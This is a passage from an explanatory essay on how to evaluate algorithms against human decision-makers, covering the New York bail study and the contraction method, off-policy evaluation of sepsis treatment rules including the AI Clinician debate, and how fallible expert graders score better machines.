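1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what all of them did.
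2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk, using only facts that were on file at the hearing.
3. Detain the 100 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 800, as many as the stricter judge released.
4. Count the failures among the 800.

If 60 of the 100 failed, 120 of the remaining 800 did.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 150 |
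| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 800 | 120 |

The algorithm only detains people whom the lenient judge released, so every outcome used here is observed, and nobody has to guess what the people the judge detained would have done if released.

Keeping the release rate equal also lets us compare the two methods without agreeing on the loss weight w. Both methods detain 200 people from similar caseloads. If the algorithm's version releases 30 fewer people who go on to fail, then 30 more of the people it detains would have failed, so it also makes 30 fewer needless detentions. Its loss is lower by 30 + 30w, which is an improvement whatever w is.

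Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 15 failures between two caseloads of this size, so a gap of 30 is only suggestive. Real studies need many more cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

### How the assumptions can fail

The cases must reach the judges more or less at random. If the court sends its most serious cases to the stricter judge, his 150 failures may reflect harder cases, and the algorithm would get credit for the lenient judge's easier ones. An evaluator can check whether the two caseloads match on age, charge and criminal record, but not on anything that went unrecorded.

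The judges must also differ in leniency, and the method works only up to the release rate of the most lenient judge. The example contains no evidence about an algorithm that would release 950 people.

The method assumes that the choice of judge affects the outcome only by affecting who goes free. Economists call something with this property an *instrumental variable*. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and uses the judge as an instrumental variable in a more formal analysis. The assumption is false if the stricter judge makes people leave a $2,000 deposit and the lenient judge lets them go with a warning. A deposit gives people a reason to come back, so someone who would return after leaving one might not come back after a warning.

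Even if all this holds, the example doesn't show that the algorithm would do well alone, because the lenient judge had already removed 100 people. She may be very good at spotting danger that the files don't show. Suppose the algorithm, choosing from all 1,000, would detain 70 of her 100 and also 130 of the people she released, 72 of whom failed. It would then release 770 people she also released, with 108 known failures, and 30 people she detained. Between 0 and 30 of those 30 would have failed, so the total would be between 108 and 138, still below the stricter judge's 150. If the algorithm had released 60 of her 100, the range would have been twice as wide, and might have been too wide to show which did better.

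### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applies contraction to release decisions in New York City, where judges decided whether to release 758,027 defendants between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside about a quarter of the cases for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, so "crime" in the main results means a missed court date.

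Their algorithm adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The researchers trained it on released defendants in four fifths of the working data and tested it on the remaining fifth.

Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. They also released almost half of the 1% whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56.3% of those missed court. That rate was lower than the 62.6% the algorithm had predicted, possibly because judges released the safer people in this group, but more than half of the people they released still missed court.

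The judges might have known this but disliked jailing people. Contraction can test that explanation, because a judge who becomes stricter should start by jailing the riskiest people still being released. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing only judges who sat in the same courthouse on the same weekday of the same month. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group jailed a further 6.6% of all defendants. These extra detentions could all have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third of them did.

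Those extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Using the algorithm to choose whom to detain would have cut them by 20.1%. It could also have achieved the same 9.9% cut by jailing 2.8% more defendants instead of 6.6%. On average across the four stricter groups, the judges' extra detentions cut missed dates by 18.7%, while the algorithm's would have cut them by 32.9%.

To check whether the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden danger, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on the people those judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model would underestimate how often the stricter judges' releases failed, but its predictions were about right. The result also counts against special insight among the stricter judges, since their releases would then have failed less often than the model predicted. If both lenient and stricter judges had special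 insight, the two effects could cancel out, but they would have to do so at every level of risk in all four groups.

### From detaining more people to choosing everyone

Contraction only adds detentions, but a court that wants to jail fewer people needs to know what would happen if the algorithm ranked everyone, including those the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this by assigning each jailed defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar records. On this estimate, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or keep missed dates constant and reduce the share of defendants jailed from 26.4% to 15.4%.

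These are the study's best-known figures, but confounding could distort them. An example from the study is a gang tattoo that judges see but the files don't record.

So the researchers also made the extreme assumption that, at each level of predicted risk, all defendants beyond the share released by the most lenient judges would certainly have missed court. Even then, the algorithm would cut missed court dates by about 14%, or the jail population by about 19%. The gain remains because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

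That is strong evidence that New York's judges ranked defendants badly. The gain for a real court is less certain, because the simulation assumes that judges would always follow the algorithm.

The researchers repeated the estimate with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties and found 18.8% fewer missed court dates and rearrests at the same release rate. Those records don't identify the judges, so they couldn't use contraction and based the figure only on copied outcomes.

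### Whether the judges wanted something else

Even if judges were trying to prevent violence, whatever the law says, that wouldn't explain why they seem bad at predicting missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found that ranking people by their risk of missing court would also have cut rearrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained on those three crimes could have cut arrests for them by 57.3% while still doing better than the judges on missed court dates.

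Judges may also care about the racial makeup of the jail population. Under their decisions, 88.9% of the people in jail were Black or Hispanic, and under the algorithm the figure would have been 90.1%. When Kleinberg and colleagues stopped the algorithm from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges did, it lost almost none of its advantage. But matching the judges is a weak standard. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City to discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a stricter limit, under which neither group's share of the jail population could exceed its share of all defendants, and the algorithm still reduced missed court dates.

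Mistakes about who could afford bail don't fully explain why judges released such risky people. A judge might have predicted the risk correctly and set $1,000 for a dangerous man, expecting him to stay in jail, and then his family paid. But the problem is just as bad among people whom judges released without bail. The riskiest 1% of that group missed court 59.2% of the time.

Nobody can list every aim a judge might have, so Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of whether judges were achieving them in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and they made the recommended decision much more often than the others. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines.

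This is the weakest of their checks, because a recommendation can change a judge's incentives without telling her anything. A judge who releases someone on official advice has an excuse if it goes badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions, some made with a recommendation and some without. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, and she thinks this may be because they change the consequences of a decision for the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election follow advice to detain much more often, with little change in misconduct. The Philadelphia judges may also have wanted protection from blame.

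### Noise, and a test for mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, without showing it what any defendant went on to do. It learned the judges' general habits but none of the details that swayed them in individual cases. If those details were useful, the judges should have outperformed the model.

Instead, the model outperformed the judges, though its improvement was only about half that of the algorithm trained on outcomes. Some of this improvement could come from averaging many judges' opinions, but models each trained on a single judge's cases also outperformed the judges. Whatever moved judges away from their usual habits, perhaps a defendant's manner or their own mood, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

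Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks the more cautious question of when a judge's record can prove that she made systematic mistakes, given that she may have private information and her own view of how bad each error is.

Suppose that, among defendants who have never missed a court date, a judge releases 80 in every 100, and 6 of those released fail. A more lenient colleague releases 96 in every 100, and 7 fail. Even if the 4 whom the colleague detained would all have failed, no more than 11 in every 100 of these defendants would fail if released. Six of the people the first judge released failed, so at most 5 of the 20 she detained, or 25%, would have failed. Suppose also that she releases some people who have missed court before, and 40% of them fail.

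If she were ranking people correctly and had one cut-off, everyone she detained would be at least as risky as everyone she released. Private information can't explain why this isn't so, because the 40% and the 25% already include the effects of whatever she knew. The only remaining defence is that she minds a missed court date less when the person has a bad record. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which characteristics may legitimately affect how much she minds.

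*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports Rambachan's finding that at least 20% of judges in New York make mistakes. The test detects only mistakes that no allowed value of the hidden outcomes could explain, so the true share could be much higher.

### Judges who override the algorithm

In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that no court was using. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who saw a risk score and could override it. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to introduce such a score. For each judge, the study compared the rate of defendant misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the same share of defendants by score alone.

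To do this, Angelova and colleagues needed to know what would happen if everyone with a low enough score went free. No judge releases all of them, so they extended the trend across judges. Suppose that one judge releases 80% of low scorers and 10% of those released offend or miss court, while another releases 90% and 11% do. Continuing the line to 100% gives 12%. Unlike contraction, this method goes beyond what any judge actually did, and it fails if the last few people are far more dangerous than the trend suggests. They also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and putting bounds on the rest, and got similar results.

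On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the score. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

But one judge in ten did better than the score. Those judges released as many people as the others and had similar experience and politics. The one notable difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their decisions also beat those of a model trained to imitate them, unlike the decisions of the New York judges as a whole. They must have been using accurate information that was not in the recorded data.

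The weaker judges also used information that the score lacked, but used it badly. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After one defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other people who looked low-risk, although the arrest was almost no evidence about those people. In a survey, they put far more weight than the better judges on race and other demographic factors, and less on mental health, drug use and whether the person could pay.

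This makes the average a poor guide to policy. A court that made the score binding would reduce misconduct overall, but it would also override the judges who were making better decisions than the score.

### Cases on which every judge agrees

If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, even the most lenient judges' decisions provide no data on how such defendants behave when released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that standard statistical corrections fail here too, because they assume that every case has a real chance of producing a recorded outcome. It proposes learning from experts' decisions where they agree and from outcomes elsewhere.

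*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a version of this in simulations of child maltreatment screening, where the true answer is known for every call. When outcomes were available only for calls a worker had chosen to investigate, combining them with expert agreement gave better predictions than the rival methods in every setting except the one the researchers had identified as the method's failure mode. In real data nobody has the true answers, so it's hard to tell whether that setting applies.

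Bail may offer few chances to use the method. In New York, judges were most consistent about low-risk defendants, whom they nearly always released, so most of their outcomes were already known. Judges were most erratic about high-risk defendants, which was bad for the city but made contraction possible.

Researchers can also avoid comparing judges by trying to record everything the judges saw. *Triage Score* (2026) adds the affidavits in which police describe each arrest to the usual data, and maintains that the result includes all the information the judges had. The affidavits make hidden confounding less likely, but one written before the hearing would not mention a threat that Clark's brother made during it. The method also needs some people with similar files to have been released.

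### Why New York and Dane County came out differently

In New York an algorithm clearly beat the judges. In Dane County a risk score called for bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, and it was not clearly better than the judge at any setting of the loss weight. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | New York | Dane County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | Decision trees trained on the city's own cases | Whole-number risk ratings and a fixed formula |
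| Strictness | Set to match the judges | Set by the formula, harsher than the judge |
| Main bad outcome | Missed court date | New crime |
| Alternative to release | Actually staying in jail | Being told to post cash bail |

The Dane County and New York algorithms are very different. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) describes the Dane County ratings as whole numbers from 1 to 6, which group many different people together. The New York algorithm can give almost everyone a different risk, and it was trained on cases from the same courts in which the researchers tested it. Its sophistication explains only part of its success. Kleinberg and colleagues report that a logistic regression, a much simpler formula, also beat the judges, though the gain from the New York algorithm's decision trees was 25% larger.

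Strictness probably matters more. In the example of the two judges with 1,000 cases each, the algorithm could detain another 200 people, of whom 50 failed. It would then release 600 people, with 70 failures. Compared with the stricter judge, it would prevent 80 more failures but make 120 more needless detentions. If the two kinds of error count equally, that is 40 more errors than the judge made. With the same ranking of defendants, the algorithm made 60 fewer errors than he did when it released as many people as he did.

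The Dane County result could likewise reflect a harsh cut-off, a poor ranking or both. The New York method rules out a harsh cut-off by design, so it can't show what happens when a court adopts an algorithm with a badly chosen cut-off, a mistake real courts can make.

The studies also define error differently. Liu and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Under the counterfactual approach, whether a decision was right depends on what the person would have done otherwise. The consequentialist approach adds up the losses from what happened and from the decisions themselves. The Dane County analysis is counterfactual, so it can count a demand for bail as correct even though the person paid and then offended. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose approach is closer to the consequentialist one, would count that person as released and record the failure. Liu and colleagues warn that the counterfactual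 approach needs further assumptions to account for both potential outcomes, such as that detention never causes an offence that release would have prevented.

Finally, the judges were different. The New York figures average over many judges, who already had advice from a six-item checklist. The Dane County trial may have involved very few judges. If one judge in ten can beat a risk score, a trial that small could easily have included one of them.

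The mid-Atlantic study falls between the two because it tested a score that a court was using, but at each judge's own release rate. The score beat nine judges in ten. This suggests that an ordinary risk score can rank defendants better than most judges do, and that Dane County's score might look better with a more lenient cut-off, though nobody has shown this for Dane County.

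## Estimating an untried decision rule from past records

The New York study worked because judges who heard similar cases differed in leniency. Hospital records often contain no such comparison. They list what the doctors did, some of what they knew, and who survived. An evaluator may still want to know how those patients would have fared if an untried machine had chosen their treatment. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how another rule would perform. Researchers use it when a trial with random assignment would be too dangerous or expensive.

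Suppose 100 patients have the same illness and similar records. Doctors give treatment A to 80 of them, of whom 60 survive, and treatment B to the other 20, of whom 18 survive. In total, 78 survive. How many would have survived if a machine had made the decisions and given B to everyone?

### Three estimates

One method is to predict the missing outcomes. The evaluator uses the records to build a model of survival, then applies it to the machine's choices. Let x be a patient's recorded facts, m the machine's choice for that patient, and q(x, m) the predicted chance of survival under that choice. Then

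estimated survival = average over all patients of q(x, m).

Of the patients who got B, 90% survived, so the model predicts 0.9 for everyone and the estimate is 90%. This method needs a model that predicts accurately for patients who did not get the treatment the machine would choose. That is harder when patients differ, because the model has to extrapolate from the kinds of patients doctors gave B. The problem is worse when the machine always picks the treatment with the best prediction, because it will tend to pick treatments that the model overrates.

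The second method, *reweighting*, uses only the cases in which the doctor happened to do what the machine would do, and counts each one several times to stand in for the rest. Let y be 1 if the patient survived and 0 if not, and let p(m | x) be the chance that doctors choose m for a patient with record x. Then

estimated survival = average over all patients of y / p(m | x) if the doctor chose m, and 0 otherwise.

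The doctors chose B for 20% of patients, so each B patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 18 survivors count as 90, and 90 out of 100 is again 90%. Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling. It doesn't require a model of the illness, but the probabilities must be right, and every kind of patient must have some chance of getting the machine's choice. If doctors never give B to people over 80, no weight can make up for the missing cases. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

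The *doubly robust* method starts with the model's predictions and uses the reweighted cases to correct them:

estimated survival = average over all patients of q(x, m) + c,

where the correction c is (y − q(x, m)) / p(m | x) if the doctor chose m, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 70% of patients would survive on B. That would mean 14 survivors among the 20 who got B, but 18 actually survived. Each of the 4 extra survivors counts five times, which adds 20 to the 70 predicted survivors and brings the estimate back to 90%. Now suppose the model is right, but the evaluator wrongly thinks doctors choose B 40% of the time. Reweighting alone would give 18 × 2.5 = 45 survivors, or 45%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 90%, because the model's errors for the 20 patients add up to zero. If both are wrong, the estimate is 70 + 4 × 2.5 = 80 survivors, or 80%.

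*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proves that the doubly robust method is accurate if either the model of outcomes or the model of past decisions is good. Internet advertising is one of the paper's main applications. An evaluator can know the exact probability of each choice when a website picks its adverts partly at random, but has to estimate the probabilities of doctors' decisions.

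Even with perfect models, 20 patients are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for survival on B runs from about 70% to 97%, which includes the doctors' 78%.

### When the doctors saw more than the records

All three methods assume that, among patients with the same records, those who got A would have done as well on B as those who actually got B. Double robustness does not help if this is false, because both models use the same records.

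Suppose some patients looked less ill than others, perhaps because of how they breathed and talked, but nobody recorded this. Suppose also that A and B work equally well.

| | Got A | Got B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked less ill | 45 of 50 survived | 18 of 20 survived |
| Looked more ill | 15 of 30 survived | no patients |
| Total | 60 of 80 survived | 18 of 20 survived |

The totals are the same as before, and 90% of the patients who looked less ill and 50% of those who looked more ill survive whichever treatment they get. If everyone got B, 63 + 15 = 78 would survive, the same number as under the doctors' choices. The machine's apparent 12-point advantage came entirely from the doctors' habit of giving B to healthier patients.

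B could even be the worse treatment. If only 30% of the patients who looked more ill would survive on it, the machine's rule would save 72 people. We can't rule this out from the records, because none of those patients got B. A million more patients like these would produce the same misleading 90% with a much narrower confidence interval.

### How strong the hidden factor would have to be

If the evaluator assumes nothing about the 80 patients who got A, the machine's rule could save from 18 to 98 people. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the evaluator works out how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

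Let r be the share of those 80 who would have survived on B. The machine's rule then saves 18 + 80r people, which is more than 78 only if r is above 0.75. So the machine does better unless at least 25% of these patients would have died on B, compared with 10% of those who actually got it. That would require the doctors to have picked out patients with at least 2.5 times the risk. An evaluator who thinks they could have picked out patients with at most twice the risk can conclude that the machine's rule saves at least 82. This limit can't be estimated from the data, but people who know the ward may be able to defend one.

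A popular summary is the *E-value*, which the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. If one group's risk is R times the other's, with R above 1, then

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

In the example, 25% of A patients and 10% of B patients died, so R is 2.5 and the E-value is about 4.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it made death 4.4 times as likely and was 4.4 times as common among A patients. If one of these ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher. In the table, looking more ill made death five times as likely, and only A patients looked more ill.

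Whether 4.4 is reassuring depends on the setting. In intensive care, an experienced doctor may be able to tell at a glance which patients are several times as likely to die.

### Long sequences of decisions

A patient in intensive care needs new decisions every few hours. Evaluating a machine's rule by reweighting requires patients whose doctors chose what the machine would have chosen at every decision. Each patient's weight is the product of the weights for the separate decisions. This table shows how many of 10,000 patients remain usable, assuming agreement at one decision doesn't affect agreement at the next.

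| Chance of agreement at each decision | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 13 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9,000 | 5,905 | 2,542 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 1 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3 | 0 |

If the rule matches the recorded treatment at 20% of decisions, only about three patients have records that match it on all five decisions, and each counts as 3,125 patients in the estimate. If one more of the three had died, the estimated survival rate would have fallen by roughly a third.

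Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in real records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their test data covered 3,855 patients, with a decision every four hours and an average of 13 decisions per patient. On average, only 25 patients had received exactly the treatments their learned rule recommended, and these patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods. Even a rule that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating rules that stay close to what doctors already do, or that give some probability to several treatments.

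Hidden factors also cause larger errors over a long sequence of decisions, a problem that *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) addresses. If they make each decision's probability wrong by a factor of 1.2, always in the same direction, a patient's weight after 13 decisions is wrong by a factor of about 11.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to show by these methods that a machine treats patients better than doctors do, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 others.

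For each four-hour period, the system sorts the patient into one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

Using weighted importance sampling, Komorowski and colleagues estimated an average score of 84.5 for the AI and 56.9 for the doctors. If we treat the score as survivors minus deaths per 100 patients, about 8% of patients would die under the AI and 22% under the doctors. That would be an extraordinary improvement, because the same paper says that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. The improvement would have come mainly from giving less fluid and more vasopressor. The paper also reported that mortality was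 lowest among patients whose doctors gave roughly the doses the AI recommended.

The press article *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* went further, reporting that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. That sounds like a claim about individual decisions, but off-policy evaluation estimates only averages.

Gottesman and colleagues had published their warnings about such methods a few months earlier, and three of the AI Clinician's creators, including Komorowski, were co-authors. Using the same hospital database and a similar set-up, the group found that a rule of never giving either drug seemed to outperform all the others under one form of weighted importance sampling. The method keeps only patients whose treatment matched the rule. Patients who never got either drug were mostly healthier, so they usually survived.

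They also tested the argument that patients do best when their doses match the machine's. Mortality forms a U shape when plotted against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and is lowest where the gap is zero. But the plots looked much the same for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were so small that a small gap mainly meant the patient had received a small dose.

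Another of their checks raises doubts about which rule counts as "the machine". They grouped patients into 100 states with a standard clustering program, learned a treatment rule, and repeated this four times with different random starting points. The new rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so the five rules can't all be optimal.

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the AI Clinician's results contained the same warning sign. Its developers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter and colleagues also objected that the evaluation gives almost no weight to patients whom the AI would have treated very differently. A patient's death despite good care therefore counts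 against the doctors, but hardly counts against the AI if it would have recommended a very different treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the score for giving no drugs is based only on the healthiest patients, so it can't be compared with the other scores. They argued that if the same bias had driven their result, the AI would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They added that where the AI and the doctors differ, the method provides little evidence about either, regardless of who was right.

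This reply shows that the AI had not simply learned to leave patients alone. It doesn't show that the AI's score is right, because the score also depends on which patients' treatment happened to match the AI's recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues said that in over two thirds of the 750 states, at least 5% of the treatment decisions in the training data matched the AI's recommendation. That is reasonable support for a single decision but little for a sequence. If exactly 5% matched each time, one patient in 8,000 would match for three consecutive four-hour periods.

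Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the system and gave the example of a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because they used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues also fairly objected that one example from a different model proves little about theirs.

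The criticism of the four-hour periods has held up better. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary may show a patient with normal blood pressure who got a vasopressor, and the system may learn that giving vasopressors to such patients is good treatment. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best and most stable results with one-hour and two-hour periods. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which reports a simulated trial, models that learn from fixed periods adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. Standard evaluation can't detect this problem if it uses records divided in the same way.

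In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and had asked for prospective trials from the start. No published trial seems to have tested whether it saves lives. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined it against four defined clinical hazards. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how its advice affects doctors' prescriptions. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an attempt to apply it in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

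### Newer studies of the same kind

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a rule for when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first drug for septic shock. In records of 10,217 patients at 227 US hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 31%, while the rule would have given it to 87%. The rule scored better than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling, and the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment was similar to the rule's recommendation.

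Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding more seriously than the earlier work did. They calculated E-values and tested for an effect on an outcome that the drug could not plausibly change, such as whether a death fell in an odd or even time block. An apparent effect there would be a sign of bias. But a 19% reduction in odds corresponds to an E-value of only about 1.5 to 1.8, depending on how the odds are converted to risks. The data omitted the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control, and either might be a strong enough confounder to explain the reduction. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that the model makes these decisions better than clinicians. The researchers plan to try the model in real clinical settings,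 according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

A large E-value can mislead too. In the preprint *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to evaluate a machine's choice of clot-preventing drugs. Reweighting was unworkable because the effective sample was only 0.21% of the data, so Rhee used a form of outcome prediction. On a score based mainly on disability three months later, the machine seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37.

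Rhee then subtracted from each patient's score the result predicted from their condition on arrival. That condition doesn't depend on which rule decides their treatment, so the subtraction should not change the true gap between the machine and the doctors. But the estimated gap fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. Differences in how ill patients were to begin with had apparently inflated the machine's advantage in the first estimate. Rhee estimates that the subtraction could also remove up to 27% of a real benefit, but this is too little to explain the 75% fall in the gap.

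The E-value did not reflect this because it concerns factors outside the records, whereas the severity of these strokes was recorded but poorly accounted for in the estimate. Rhee's calculation of the E-value also oddly divides the benefit by its standard error, so a tiny benefit can get a large E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

An average can also hide worse performance in the cases where doctors most need help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the model was an estimated 2.97 points ahead of the doctors using weighted importance sampling, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.61. Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, it was 2.98 points behind, although that interval ran from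 6.24 behind to 1.38 ahead. The drop in performance compared with other patients was statistically significant.

Sivaraman and colleagues gave each of 228 US critical care physicians written descriptions of up to six complex cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had decided in advance which treatments counted as optimal. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have been optimal 31.8% of the time, yet physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They often changed poor advice into a similar but better plan. Their lead over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and no patients were involved.

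## Human judgement as the grader of a better machine

Sivaraman and colleagues scored the sepsis model's advice against the treatments that a panel of five experts considered optimal. If the model's advice for some patient had been better than the panel's choice, it would have lowered the model's score. The same can happen wherever people decide which answers count as correct, and the effect is large even when the grader is good.

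### What the grader's marks measure

Suppose a machine answers 400 yes-or-no questions and gets 95% of them right, making 20 mistakes. The grader marks the machine by comparing its answers with her own, which are 85% right, with 60 mistakes. If their errors are independent, she is also wrong on 15% of the machine's mistakes, which is 3 questions.

| | Grader right | Grader wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
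| Machine right | 323 | 57 | 380 |
| Machine wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The grader marks an answer correct whenever it matches hers. Her answers match the machine's on the 323 questions that both get right and on the 3 that both get wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The machine therefore scores 326 out of 400, or 81.5%. A perfect machine would match the grader only where she is right, so it would score 85%. A copy of the grader would score 100%, though it would be right only 85% of the time.

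If m is the machine's accuracy and g is the grader's, then

score = m × g + (1 − m) × (1 − g) = (1 − g) + (2g − 1) × m.

When g is 0.85, the score is 0.15 + 0.7m. A better machine still gets a higher score, but each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.7 points. An evaluator who knows g can also calculate the machine's accuracy from its score. For example, a score of 0.815 gives (0.815 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.95. So if errors are independent, a mediocre grader can rank machines correctly, as long as she does better than a coin toss. She can't use her own marks to compare a machine with herself, because she would always score 100%.

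Shared errors can spoil the ranking too. Let s be the share of questions that both get wrong. Both are right on a share m + g − 1 + s, so

score = m + g − 1 + 2s.

Suppose a grader answers 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 95% correctly, and the machine's score is the share of questions on which the two agree. That score is 80% + 2s, where s is the share of questions both get wrong, which can be anything from 0 to 5%. If the machine and the grader never make the same mistake, the machine scores 80%. If the grader shares all the machine's mistakes, the machine scores 90%, which is more than the 85% a perfect machine would score. Shared errors therefore raise a machine's score while making the score a worse guide to accuracy. A machine that is right only 70% of the time could also score 85%, if it makes all the grader's mistakes as well as some of its own.

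A machine that learned from the decisions of people with the same training as the grader is likely to share the grader's errors. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest may then end up with a good imitation of the grader.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, closer to the centre than convention advised. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, and AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in 10,000. An expert marking moves one at a time would probably have marked it wrong, but AlphaGo won the game and many professionals came to admire the move.

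Winning one game is weak evidence about any one of its roughly two hundred moves. But as with the saved games of Freeciv, strong programs can play on from the position many times, both after move 37 and after the moves the commentators expected. This test matters because strange moves are sometimes bad. Two games later, AlphaGo again played moves that looked like mistakes, but these were mistakes, and it lost the game.

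### How far expert graders disagree

Outside games, there is usually no answer key to check graders against, but disagreement between graders puts an upper limit on their accuracy. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

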